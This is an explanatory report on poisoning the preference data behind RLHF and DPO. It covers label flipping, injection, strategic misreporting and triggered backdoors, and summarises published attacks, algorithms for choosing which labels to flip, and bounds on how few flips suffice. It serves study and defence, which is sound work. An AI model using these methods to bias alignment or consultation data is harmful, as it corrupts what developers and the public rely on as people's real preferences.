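# Adversarial input that biases machine-learning systems which learn societal preferences

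## How a system learns what a society prefers, and where false input enters

Some machine-learning systems infer what people want from evidence people supply, and then act on the result. The evidence can be a vote on a consultation site, a star rating, a record of what somebody clicked, or a paid worker's choice of the better of two chatbot answers. Everyone who supplies it is a contributor, whether or not they know a system is learning from them. Adversarial input is data that someone makes or alters so that the system reaches a conclusion that serves their own interests.

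False input can distort what a system meant to act on a society's preferences learns about them, without changing anyone's mind. Almost no one has tested this on a society. Most research has used small pools of paid annotators or public voting sites, so the findings may not hold for societal preferences.

### From one comparison to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT in 2022 by training GPT-3 on human judgements. The model is old by now, but the paper has enough detail to trace a single preference through the process. A contractor sees a prompt, often one that a customer typed into OpenAI's test interface, and ranks four to nine candidate answers. OpenAI then splits the ranking into pairs, so nine answers produce 36 comparisons, each recording which of two answers the contractor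 preferred. This part of OpenAI's data had about 33,000 prompts.

The comparisons go into a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, a score for how much people prefer that answer. Scores and choices are different kinds of thing, and the usual bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model. It is the assumption that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

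$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred over the other. If one option's score is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. These chances depend only on the gap between the scores, so an attacker can favor an option by raising its score or lowering its rivals' scores, whichever is easier.

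Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, with $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the answer that won the comparison and $y_l$ for the one that lost, it minimises the negative log-likelihood

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

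This expression treats honest and false records alike. Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 80 prefer A. The loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is log(80/20), about 1.39. If an attacker reverses 30 of the 80 records that favour A, the gap drops to zero, and one more reversal puts B ahead. Changing the recorded answer of an existing comparison is called a label flip. Adding new records is called injection, and an attacker who can only do that needs 60 extra comparisons favouring B to reach the same tie. Both are forms of poisoning, which is adversarial input placed in the data on which developers train a system. The attack budget is the number or share of records that the attacker can change or add. Real reward models don't follow this arithmetic exactly because all prompts share one network. A false comparison can move the scores of texts that nobody compared, and honest comparisons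 on similar texts can pull them back.

What remains is to turn scores into behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a language model that can follow instructions, then fit a reward model to preferences, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well; Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as the basic three-step recipe. The trained language model is the policy $\pi$, the rule by which the system chooses what to say. Its training objective has two parts:

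$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term penalises drift away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data. Under the best possible policy for this objective, the probability of an answer is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If poisoning raises the score of one answer by δ and leaves the others unchanged, the odds of that answer against any other rise by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With β at 0.1, raising the score by only 0.3 multiplies those odds by about twenty. Actual training does not reach this optimum, so the figure is an idealisation, but a small bias in the reward model can still produce a large bias in the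 system's answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the best policy and solved it for the score, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the loss becomes a function of the policy itself:

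$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

A comparison now acts on the policy directly, with no intermediate model that a developer could inspect for odd scores. The gradient of this loss gives a comparison more weight the more the current policy contradicts it. Rafailov and colleagues present this as a strength, and in their experiments a version without the weighting could make the language model degenerate. The weighting also helps someone who submits false comparisons, at least at first. If the policy's implied probability of preferring A is already 95%, an honest record in A's favour gets a weight of 0.05, and a flipped copy of it gets 0.95. Over a full training run the opposing pulls balance out much as in the example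 of the 100 people, so honest records can still outweigh flipped ones.

Attackers can introduce false input at points other than the label. Rafailov and colleagues remark that developers would like to reuse public preference data sets instead of gathering their own. Reuse is sensible, but it means that anyone who contributed to the public set has also contributed to the model. Customers supplied most of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used at OpenAI. The researchers removed near-duplicates and allowed at most 200 prompts per user ID. They do not describe these rules as security measures, but the cap would limit how much an attacker could submit from one account. Developers can also collect fresh comparisons on the newest policy and repeat the cycle, so a bias that enters in one round can shape the answers compared in the next.

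### Baum's account of manipulation

The idea that someone might corrupt a system's reading of a whole society comes more from ethics than from machine learning. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) examines proposals to match an AI system's values to the combined values of society. He calls this approach social choice ethics, after the field that studies how groups turn many preferences into one decision. Baum points out that there is no single answer to what society values. The answer depends on standing (whose preferences count), measurement (how the system obtains each person's preferences) and aggregation (how it combines them). Someone has to settle these before society's values can be combined, so using the combined values to settle them would be circular.

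Baum defines manipulation as any action that changes the combined values and so leads to an outcome the actor prefers. The definition is deliberately broad, covering both teaching ethics and genocide.

Baum distinguishes between manipulating a system's design and manipulating its implementation. Manipulating the design means biasing the rules by giving standing only to allies, asking loaded questions, or weighting groups unequally, as gerrymandering does with voters. Designers can do this themselves, and outsiders can do it by hacking the system or influencing the people who build it. Baum notes that a hacker could add or remove votes, change their content, or change the count. Manipulating the implementation leaves the rules intact but changes the people or values they apply to. For example, if everyone alive has standing, killing opponents changes who has it. Forced assimilation changes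 what people value, and so changes what a system that measures their values will find. Baum's table has no entry for manipulating aggregation through implementation because he treats any change in how values are combined as a change of design.

In his discussion of implementation, Baum calls adversarial input an important means of manipulating both standing and measurement. He reasons that people can alter the input to current machine-learning algorithms so that the algorithms misread it. A system built on social choice may need input to establish who has standing and what those individuals value, and someone could corrupt either kind. For example, if a city used a model to estimate residents' preferences from posts on a discussion forum, someone could invent residents to distort the estimate of who counts, or doctor posts under real residents' names to distort the estimate of what they value.

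The evidence for this is thin. Baum supports it with a review of research on adversarial machine learning but reports no experiment on learned preferences, and he allows that systems using other algorithms might be vulnerable in a different way or not at all. He also describes altered inputs that cause "faulty pattern recognition", which fits text crafted to fool a trained model better than it fits poisoning. A reward model fitted to poisoned comparisons may accurately recognise the pattern in its data, but that pattern is false because somebody forged part of the data.

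Most of the other manipulations Baum describes would work even if the system measured preferences perfectly. If a propaganda campaign persuaded a tenth of the public to switch from A to B, a flawless system would correctly report the switch, whatever one thinks of the campaign. A forger could produce the same scores by changing those answers in the database while nobody changes their mind. The two sets of records can be identical line by line, so no analysis of the comparisons alone can distinguish persuasion from forgery. Distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as where the records came from.

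Tactical voting falls between these cases. It is strategic misreporting, in which a real contributor gives untrue answers to pull the outcome towards their real preferences. Baum lists it as people manipulating their own measured values, and cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result that the incentive cannot be removed under common conditions. This report treats tactical voting as adversarial input because the false answer enters as data and nobody's values change, although many people would hesitate to call a tactical voter an attacker. Baum's proposed remedies range from ethical standards for manipulation to avoiding social choice altogether, and cover far more than false data.

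### Do such systems exist?

Baum wrote in 2024 that AI systems built on social choice were uncommon and used mainly for research. He concluded that there was little need yet to deal with manipulation of those systems, and recommended watching for when that changes.

An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, treat RLHF and DPO as unacknowledged voting systems in which the loss function combines the votes. They rely mainly on a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to people who disagree amounts to a Borda count, which scores each option by its average rank. If so, these methods share the Borda count's known weaknesses. Suppose 51 of 100 voters rank A over B over C, and 49 rank B over C over A. Between A and B alone, A wins 51 to 49. If C is added, with two points for a first place and one for a second, B wins with 149 points to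 A's 102. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to every person's choice on every pair also puts B first. A supporter of B can therefore change the winner by getting C into the comparisons, without giving a false answer. More generally, An and Du conclude that contributors who understand the rule can shape the result by how they label and by which comparisons they supply. They also repeat a caution from Dai and Fleisig that theorems about voting do not transfer automatically, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast range of possible answers and changes while the data comes in.

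Preference data is still in use. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the document that accompanies a model's release), Anthropic says that crowd workers help to improve its models through "preference selection". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning among the model's training text. But the system card also says that post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned to predict text, aims at the values in Claude's constitution, which Anthropic publishes. The workers' choices therefore help to reach a target that Anthropic set. Post-training also now includes more than RLHF. Lambert describes RLHF as one component alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and he says it mainly influences style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

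Baum's statement therefore holds for systems designed to act on a society's combined values, but not for the machinery they would probably need. Products with very large numbers of users contain that machinery, and a successful attack on it in those products is evidence about what could happen to the more ambitious systems.

### Why an annotator pool is not a society

The quality of that evidence depends on who contributes. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and wrote that the group did not represent the people whom the models would affect. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. To save money, the researchers usually had only one contractor label each comparison, so any disagreement about it would have gone unnoticed. There is some evidence that the contractors' preferences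 were not peculiar to them. Reward models trained on data from four fifths of the labellers predicted the preferences of the rest with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labellers used in training. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group. But these contractors came from the same vendors, so their agreement does not show that the public would agree.

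OpenAI also chose its labellers partly for agreeing with its researchers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) explains why this matters by distinguishing three roles for annotators. As an extension of the designers, they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. As a source of evidence, they provide information about facts or about what a community thinks. As an authority, they decide how the system should behave because they stand in for the public. Coyne reads InstructGPT as mostly extension, with a soft cut-off for candidates who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Selecting for agreement is reasonable when annotators are an extension, but it undermines any claim to public authority, which requires a random or representative selection of people who are free to disagree with those who hired them. Diversity alone is not enough,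 because a pool can contain every relevant kind of person and still get their proportions wrong.

In a pool of 40 annotators who share the work equally, one dishonest annotator controls 2.5% of the labels, a far larger share than any single voter has in a large country. But that annotator must first be hired, and must then agree with the researchers often enough to stay. An open website that gathers a city's views has no hiring stage, and if it counts accounts instead of people, one attacker can create as many accounts as they have time for. The website also loses disagreement as a warning sign. Coyne observes that when annotators represent a population, agreement among them is the wrong measure of quality, because real populations disagree. An outlier in a pool selected for agreement looks suspicious, but the same outlier in a society may belong to a minority whose views should be counted.

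### What an attacker can control

Attackers differ in their access, knowledge and goals. Some have a copy of the data or the reward model, while others see only the public interface and have to guess the rest. They may want to promote or demote an option, or only to degrade the system until its conclusions are worthless. Someone who adds training data can also tie the effect to a trigger, such as a word or phrase. The poisoned model then shows the attacker's behaviour only when the trigger appears, which makes the behaviour hard to find by ordinary testing. Of the routes described below, only crafted text can leave the training data untouched.

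| What the attacker controls | What it helps to know | What the attacker may want |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on existing comparisons (label flips) | Which comparisons move the fitted scores most | Promote or demote an option; degrade the whole |
| New data (injection) | The format and topics of the data; how the model will be trained | Promote or demote an option, openly or behind a trigger; degrade the whole |
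| Their own answers (strategic misreporting) | The aggregation rule, and how others will probably answer | Pull the outcome towards their own preference |
| Accounts | How the site admits contributors and counts them | Promote or demote an option by weight of numbers; drown out other contributors |
| The text being judged | Which features the trained reward model scores highly | A higher or lower score than the text deserves |

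## Flipping recorded preference labels

Suppose 100 people compare two plans for a town square. Sixty prefer plan A and 40 prefer plan B, so A's score in a Bradley-Terry model is higher by log(60/40), about 0.41. Someone with access to the stored answers can reverse the result by flipping 11 of the 60 records in A's favour. B then leads 51 to 49, and the gap falls to log(49/51), about −0.04. An attacker who can only add votes needs 21 of them, because new votes for B leave A's 60 in place.

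The attacker's advantage comes from choosing which records to flip. Random errors in the same 100 records would mostly cancel out, because six in ten would turn a vote for A into a vote for B and four in ten would do the reverse. Twenty random flips would leave A ahead by 56 to 44 on average, and a tie would take 50. A training method that copes well with 20% random error can therefore fail when an attacker chooses which 11% of the labels to flip.

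With a single pair of plans, it is obvious which records to flip. But a real data set may hold tens of thousands of comparisons between different texts, and because one network scores every text, it is much harder to tell which labels affect a particular text's score.

### How an attacker picks the labels

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, treat the choice as an optimisation problem. Their attacker can flip up to k labels, cannot change the options that people compared, and wants to promote or demote a target option c. This attacker might be a hired annotator, might pay other annotators, or might infect contributors' devices with malware that answers in their name. In each case money or access limits the number of flips. For promotion, the problem is

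$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[r_{\hat\theta(\delta)}(c)\ge r_{\hat\theta(\delta)}(y_j)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(\theta;\delta),\quad \sum_i|\delta_i|\le k$$

Here δ marks the flipped labels, the $y_j$ are other options from the data, and $\hat\theta(\delta)$ is the reward model's weights after training on the altered labels. The attacker chooses flips so that the target outscores as many other options as possible, but the scores depend on a second optimisation, the developer's training run. To test a set of flips, the attacker has to train a model on the altered labels. One data set in the experiments had 1,250 comparisons, and there are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 12 of them to flip.

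Wu and colleagues developed two kinds of shortcut. Their gradient-based method pretends that a label can change by a fraction. It also replaces the count of beaten options, which moves in jumps, with the target's score minus the average score, which changes smoothly. The method then estimates how a slight change in each label would move the trained weights. At the end of training the gradient of the loss is zero, and it must be zero again after a label changes and training settles, which gives

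$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\delta} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}}{\partial\delta}$$

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Combining this with the effect of the weights on the target's score tells the attacker roughly how much each flip would help, and the attack flips the k labels with the largest estimated effect. Because the attacker does not know the random starting point of the developer's training, Wu and colleagues average the estimates over several networks with different starting points. The weakness of the method is H, which becomes far too large to invert as the network grows. They did not attempt it on a language model.

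The other method, rank-by-distance, needs no derivatives. To promote a target, the attacker ranks the comparisons by how closely the losing option resembles the target, then flips the labels of the closest k. Each flip makes an option similar to the target win, and the network generalises from that option to the target. To demote a target, the attacker instead flips the comparisons whose winning options resemble it most. Resemblance can be measured as the distance between raw features, between a network's internal representations, or between the scores that a clean reward model assigns. The raw-feature version requires no model, so a crowd worker could follow it as a rule of thumb, and Wu and colleagues regard that simplicity as a practical danger.

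The gradient-based attacks did better than rank-by-distance on simulated robots, where the data have few dimensions. Rank-by-distance did much better on product reviews scored by a neural network.

### What a small share of flips achieved

Wu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult targets. They tried to promote the option that a clean reward model scored lowest and to demote the one it scored highest. The success rate of a promotion is the share of other options that the target outscores, so 50% means the attack lifted the lowest-scored option to the middle of the ranking.

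Their most striking result comes from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a public set of about 30,000 examples in which annotators marked the less harmful of two answers. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on it, starting from LLaMA-7B, a language model that was small and old by 2026 standards. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, roughly 90, was enough for 100% success in both promotion and demotion. They ran this experiment only once because of the computation it required, compared with five times for all their others, so it is unknown how much the figure would vary between runs.

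The bias also carried over from the reward model to the policy. For a target answer chosen at random, a policy trained by RLHF on clean labels picked the target less than 1% of the time. With 1% of labels flipped, it picked the target 93% of the time, and with 5% flipped, 99%. The attack was somewhat weaker against the policy than against the reward model alone, where flipping 0.3% of labels had been enough for complete success.

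| Data | Source of the preferences | Best promotion attack, by share of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot answers | Annotators | 100% success at 0.3% (one run) |
| Hopper, a simulated robot | Reward computed by the simulator | Over 60% at 5%; about 90% at 10% |
| Reacher and Walker2D, simulated robots | Reward computed by the simulator | Just over 50% at 10% |
| Amazon reviews, neural network | Shoppers' ratings | 60–70% at 1%; 100% at 5% |
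| Amazon reviews, linear model | Shoppers' ratings | 100% at 10% |

In the robot experiments, Wu and colleagues used random policies to produce short stretches of movement and recorded the one with the higher simulator reward as the winner. Because no person expressed a preference, the results are evidence about how reward models respond to flipped labels, but not about people. Vulnerability varied widely between environments. On Reacher and Walker2D, flipping a tenth of all labels moved the worst option only to about the middle, whereas in Hopper a demotion attack succeeded almost completely with 1% flipped. Atari games, where the model has to judge images, were harder to attack than the robots overall, and the best promotion attack on them reached nearly 50% with 5% of labels flipped.

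The Amazon experiment comes closest to a system that learns what the public likes. Wu and colleagues paired reviews of home and kitchen products and recorded the one with the higher rating as the winner. Flipping 225 of the 4,500 training comparisons put the worst-scoring review above all the others. For this data, a simpler, linear model would have made the attack considerably harder with little loss of accuracy. It needed twice as many flips, and its accuracy on test data was 91.5%, compared with 92.3% for the more complex model.

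The attackers in this experiment flipped comparisons that the researchers had derived from ratings, but a shopper controls only the ratings. One false rating can change every comparison that involves the review, and a flipped comparison can contradict the ratings behind it. The experiment is therefore a better model of someone who alters the derived data, such as an employee or an intruder, than of a dishonest reviewer.

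The result on safety data also has an access problem, because the attacker could flip any label in the dataset, while an annotator can falsify only the comparisons they are assigned. Wu and colleagues tested attackers who could see and change only part of the data, and found that success fell fairly slowly as that part shrank. They ran this test on the robots and Atari games but not on the language model, so the 0.3% figure applies to an attacker with access to all the labels.

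### Why so few flips were enough, and so hard to notice

Wu and colleagues trace the weakness of the safety data to repetition. Its comparisons draw on a fairly limited set of prompts and answers, so the same answer often appears in several. If an answer appears in 12 comparisons and loses 10, an attacker can make it win all 12 by flipping ten labels, which is 0.03% of the labels in a set of 30,000. If an answer appears only once, the attacker can flip only one label that directly involves it, and must then rely on the network to generalise from similar texts.

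The same reasoning suggests that an attacker must flip a larger share of labels when the list of options is short. Suppose a city asks residents to compare 20 proposals in pairs, with each proposal appearing in 10% of all comparisons. To raise a proposal's win rate from 20% to 80%, an attacker must flip 60% of its comparisons, which is 6% of all records and twenty times the share that sufficed for the safety data. With 2,000 proposals, the same change would take 0.06%. Wu and colleagues did not test a voting site, and the calculation for a real one would be more complicated, because a model with shared features would also let votes on one proposal affect the scores of similar ones. Still, the share measured on chatbot data can't simply be applied to a public consultation.

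Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it predicts the recorded winner. Accuracy barely fell in these experiments. An attack that promotes one answer disturbs comparisons involving that answer or closely related ones, which are a tiny part of the test set, and the scores of other answers can stay roughly the same. Accuracy on preferences is also low to begin with because people disagree (OpenAI's contractors agreed on only about 73% of comparisons), so a slightly lower figure looks like ordinary disagreement. Wu and colleagues say that even a drop of more than ten points need not discredit preference data. That seems too generous when a developer has an earlier, clean version of the same data to compare with, but the targeted attacks mostly caused much smaller drops.

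An older attack from an overlapping group of researchers shows that a reward model's accuracy can stay nearly stable while the chatbot trained with it gives more harmful answers. In 2023, attacking RLHF by changing only the labels was still new. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack meant to make a chatbot give longer answers, which cost more when a provider charges by length. The method, RankPoison, started from comparisons in which the shorter answer had won. It kept those where a clean reward model gave the two answers similar safety scores, then flipped the ones with the largest difference in length until it had changed 5% of all labels. The resulting chatbot gave a longer answer than the clean one to 73.10% of prompts, against 57.09% when the researchers flipped eligible labels at random. The reward model's accuracy on safety fell only from 69.92% to 68.95%.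 Yet a separate classifier rated 9.90% of the chatbot's answers harmful, up from 7.41%, so inspecting the answers was more likely to reveal a problem than monitoring the reward model's accuracy.

### One flip shifts the DPO gradient by a fixed amount

These experiments show that flips can work, but not how few an attacker could manage with. Theory can say more for simple models. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study DPO on a data set that is already complete, and restrict themselves to log-linear policies:

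$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\psi(x,y)\cdot\theta}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\psi(x,y')\cdot\theta}}$$

A log-linear policy is like a very simple language model in which training adjusts only the weights θ. The vector $\psi(x,y)$, a list of numbers that describes an answer, stays fixed.

Take a comparison i between the answers $y_i$ and $y_i'$. Let $o_i$ be +1 if the record favours $y_i$ and −1 if it favours the other, and let $\Delta\psi_i$ be the difference between their features. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the denominators cancel and the DPO loss for this comparison is

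$$\ell_i(\theta)=-\log\sigma(t_i),\qquad t_i=o_i\,\beta\,\Delta\psi_i\cdot(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

with gradient

$$\nabla\ell_i(\theta)=-\sigma(-t_i)\,o_i\beta\,\Delta\psi_i$$

A flip reverses the sign of $o_i$ and so also of $t_i$, and the gradient becomes $+\sigma(t_i)\,o_i\beta\,\Delta\psi_i$. Subtracting the old gradient from the new one gives the effect of the flip:

$$v_i=\big[\sigma(t_i)+\sigma(-t_i)\big]\,o_i\beta\,\Delta\psi_i=o_i\beta\,\Delta\psi_i$$

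The bracket equals 1 for every value of $t_i$, so the gradient shift caused by the flip does not depend on θ and is the same vector at every stage of training.

This is because the weights DPO gives to an honest record and its flipped copy always add up to 1, like the 0.05 and 0.95 in the earlier example. A flip removes the honest record's pull and adds the flipped copy's pull in the opposite direction, so the total change is 1 whatever preference the policy implies.

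This simplifies the attacker's problem a great deal. Let $\theta^\dagger$ be the weights of the policy that the attacker wants, and let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss at those weights. The size of $g^\dagger$ reflects how hard the honest data, together with a penalty for moving away from the reference weights, pull training away from the target. Training comes to rest where the gradient is zero, and for this loss there is only one such point. The attacker therefore succeeds exactly when the chosen flips cancel $g^\dagger$:

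$$\min_{z\in\{0,1\}^n}\;\sum_i z_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i z_i v_i=-g^\dagger$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if the attacker flips comparison i and 0 if not. This is a sparse selection problem, in which the attacker picks as few vectors as possible from a fixed list so that they add up to a given total. The attacker can compute the effect of any set of flips by addition, so this version avoids the inner training problem that made Wu and colleagues' version awkward.

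Selecting which labels to flip is still NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. An exact solution may not exist either, because n comparisons allow only finitely many sums and the target may not be among them. Yang and colleagues therefore also allow a small error ε in the sum. They prove that the trained weights then lie within ε/m of the target weights, where m measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum.

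### The smallest number of flips

A lower bound on the number of flips follows almost at once. Yang and colleagues assume that no feature vector is longer than 1. The difference between two of them is then at most 2 long, and one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. An attacker who has to cancel a gradient of length $\|g^\dagger\|$ needs at least

$$\text{number of flips}\;\ge\;\frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}$$

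With a permitted leftover ε, the numerator becomes $\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon$.

In the town square example, suppose plan A has a single feature with value +1 and plan B has −1, so the difference is 2. Ignoring the penalty on the weights, the 60 records for A and the 40 for B give a gradient of 2β(100p − 60), where p is the probability, implied by the policy, that people prefer A. The gradient is zero at p = 0.6, the honest result. The attacker wants p = 0.49, where the gradient is −22β. If β is 0.1, the gradient has length 2.2 and each flip contributes 0.2, so the bound is 2.2/0.2 = 11, exactly the number of flips needed in the opening example.

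The bound is seldom this tight. If the features are only +0.25 and −0.25, the gradient at the attacker's target shrinks to 5.5β and the bound drops to 2.75, or three flips in practice. The attacker still needs 11, because each flip is weaker in the same proportion, while the formula still uses the strongest possible flip. A smaller β also doesn't necessarily make the attack harder, though the formula can be misread that way. Yang and colleagues point out that a smaller β weakens every flip, so cancelling a fixed $g^\dagger$ may take more of them. However, β also scales the pull of the honest records inside $g^\dagger$. In the example it cancels out, so a developer who lowered it would gain nothing against an attacker who wants B to win by the same margin.

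Direction matters too, because flips that push in different directions partly waste each other's effect. Yang and colleagues measure this with coherence, μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two flip vectors. If $v_{\max}$ is the length of the longest one, then k flips can shift the gradient by at most

$$v_{\max}\sqrt{k+\mu\,k(k-1)}$$

They computed the coherence μ for two groups of 401 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences data set, which pairs Reddit replies according to readers' votes. It was 0.807 for a random group and 0.263 for a group they selected for variety. By the formula, ten flips can move the gradient by up to 9.1 times $v_{\max}$ in the random group and 5.8 times in the varied one. Ten flips cannot reach a target that requires more than its group's limit, whatever algorithm the attacker uses.

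Coherence may also help explain the repetition in the safety data. When the same answer loses many comparisons, its features appear in each corresponding flip vector, so the flips tend to reinforce each other. The link is only suggestive, because Wu and colleagues attacked a neural network, while the theory covers fixed features.

Yang and colleagues describe their work as the first theoretical analysis of label flips in offline RLHF, but Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) had already derived upper and lower bounds on the cost of flipping labels for a reward model with fixed features, in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*. They assumed that the attacker could change the probability of each label by any amount instead of flipping whole labels. This idealisation makes finding the minimum-cost attack a linear programme, which standard software solves easily.

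Kusaka and colleagues also show that two sets of flips produce the same reward model if they produce the same total shift in the features. If a model has ten features and 10,000 comparisons, an attacker has to match only ten totals. There are a huge number of ways to do so, and the attacker can choose the one that needs the fewest flips. They use this to find attacks that have the same effect as existing ones but need fewer flips. In their experiments, this saved the most flips when the data set was large compared with the number of features. An attacker could therefore succeed with fewer flips than a published attack used.

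### Tests on Stanford Human Preferences

Yang and colleagues tested two algorithms for finding the flips. A greedy method starts with the total shift the attack requires, picks the comparison whose flip vector aligns best with it, subtracts that vector, and repeats until little remains or the budget runs out. A slower method uses lattice techniques, which search for whole-number combinations of vectors that land near a given point, and adds a penalty for every flip to favour small sets.

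The researchers turned each Reddit reply into features with DistilBERT, a small language model whose weights they kept fixed, and trained a log-linear policy on 20,000 comparisons. From this they computed the flip vectors. They then picked a few comparisons at random, added up their flip vectors, and used the total as the attacker's goal. The algorithms had to identify those comparisons.

The lattice method had to find 7 flips among 50 comparisons. It recovered them almost perfectly when the penalty was low but began to miss them above a certain penalty. The greedy method had to find 10 among 401. In the varied group, it often came close to the required total after about ten choices. In the random group, it made more wrong choices, and later steps sometimes took it further from the goal. This may be partly because it ranks flips by how strongly they align with the remaining shift but ignores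 the sign, so it can select a flip that moves the total in the wrong direction.

In a direct comparison, both methods found the same 7 flips among 50. The lattice method took 0.69 seconds and the greedy method about 0.00014. Yang and colleagues then retrained DPO on the clean and on the flipped labels. The two resulting policies differed by 0.224, measured as the sum of absolute differences between their probabilities, compared with about 0.012 between policies trained on the recovered flips and on the flips they had planted. The attack therefore appears to have moved the policy far from the clean one. The smaller distance is only weak evidence that the attack came close to its goal, because it hardly changed even in runs where the lattice method missed most of the planted flips. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small training sets, on which different flips can lead to similar policies.

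The way the researchers chose the goals is a more serious limitation. Each goal was the sum of a few flips that they had planted, so a small solution always existed. A real attacker starts from a behaviour, such as favouring one political party, and may find that no feasible set of flips produces it. The tests show that the algorithms can find a small set of flips when there is one, but not how many it would take to make a policy do something harmful, and even 7 out of 50 is 14% of the data.

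The features also violated an assumption of the lower bound. Yang and colleagues set β to 1, so the theorem allows flip vectors a length of at most 2, but the longest in their group of 50 measured about 3.47. A developer who used the formula unchanged could therefore overestimate the minimum number of flips. For a required shift of 24, the formula gives a minimum of 12, but 7 flips of length 3.47 could in principle be enough. The developer can correct this by dividing the required shift by the length of the longest flip vector in the data, or by rescaling the features first.

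### What the log-linear assumption leaves out

A language model learns its features as it trains. Yang and colleagues show that a flip still changes the DPO gradient by an exact amount in that case, but the fixed difference in features gives way to a difference in how the two answers' log-probabilities respond to the weights:

$$v_i(\theta)=o_i\beta\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i'\mid x_i)\big)$$

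This vector depends on θ, so it changes during training. An attacker can compute the vectors at the target weights, which requires a separate pass through the network for each comparison, and look for flips that cancel the gradient there. But this only makes the target a point where training could stop. The loss of a neural network may have many such points, and training may stop at another one. A small remaining gradient also no longer guarantees a policy close to the target.

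In RLHF with a separate reward model, a flip again shifts the reward model's gradient by a constant vector if that model is linear in fixed features. But this shift alone doesn't determine the final behaviour, because the policy is then trained on the poisoned scores, and the result also depends on the training algorithm, the penalty for drift and the kind of policy. The theory also assumes that the attacker knows the features and the whole data set, which is more realistic for a public data set and a known model than for a company's private records.

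The evidence that flips work on large models therefore comes from experiments such as those of Wu and colleagues, and the lower bound gives developers of these models no guarantee. Wu and colleagues found the standard defences they tried unreliable. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) has since proposed versions of DPO meant to withstand a limited number of flips.

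## Adding poisoned comparisons to the data

An attacker who adds comparisons can write the prompt, both answers and the verdict, and so can introduce a brand, an opinion or a trigger that the honest data never contained. Flipping labels only changes the verdicts on texts that other people supplied. If none of those texts mentions a certain soft drink, no set of flips can directly teach a reward model to favour it. The drawback of adding comparisons, for the attacker, is that the honest records stay in place, as in the town square example.

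An attacker who writes the options may not need any false verdicts. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack on image generators in which the attacker alters a picture almost imperceptibly, but in a way that gives the model's internal representation of it the features of a different concept. The attacker then pairs the altered picture with a worse one. Honest annotators choose the altered picture, which teaches the model to favour the hidden concept. Checking whether the annotators were honest would not reveal the attack.

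### Planting praise or criticism

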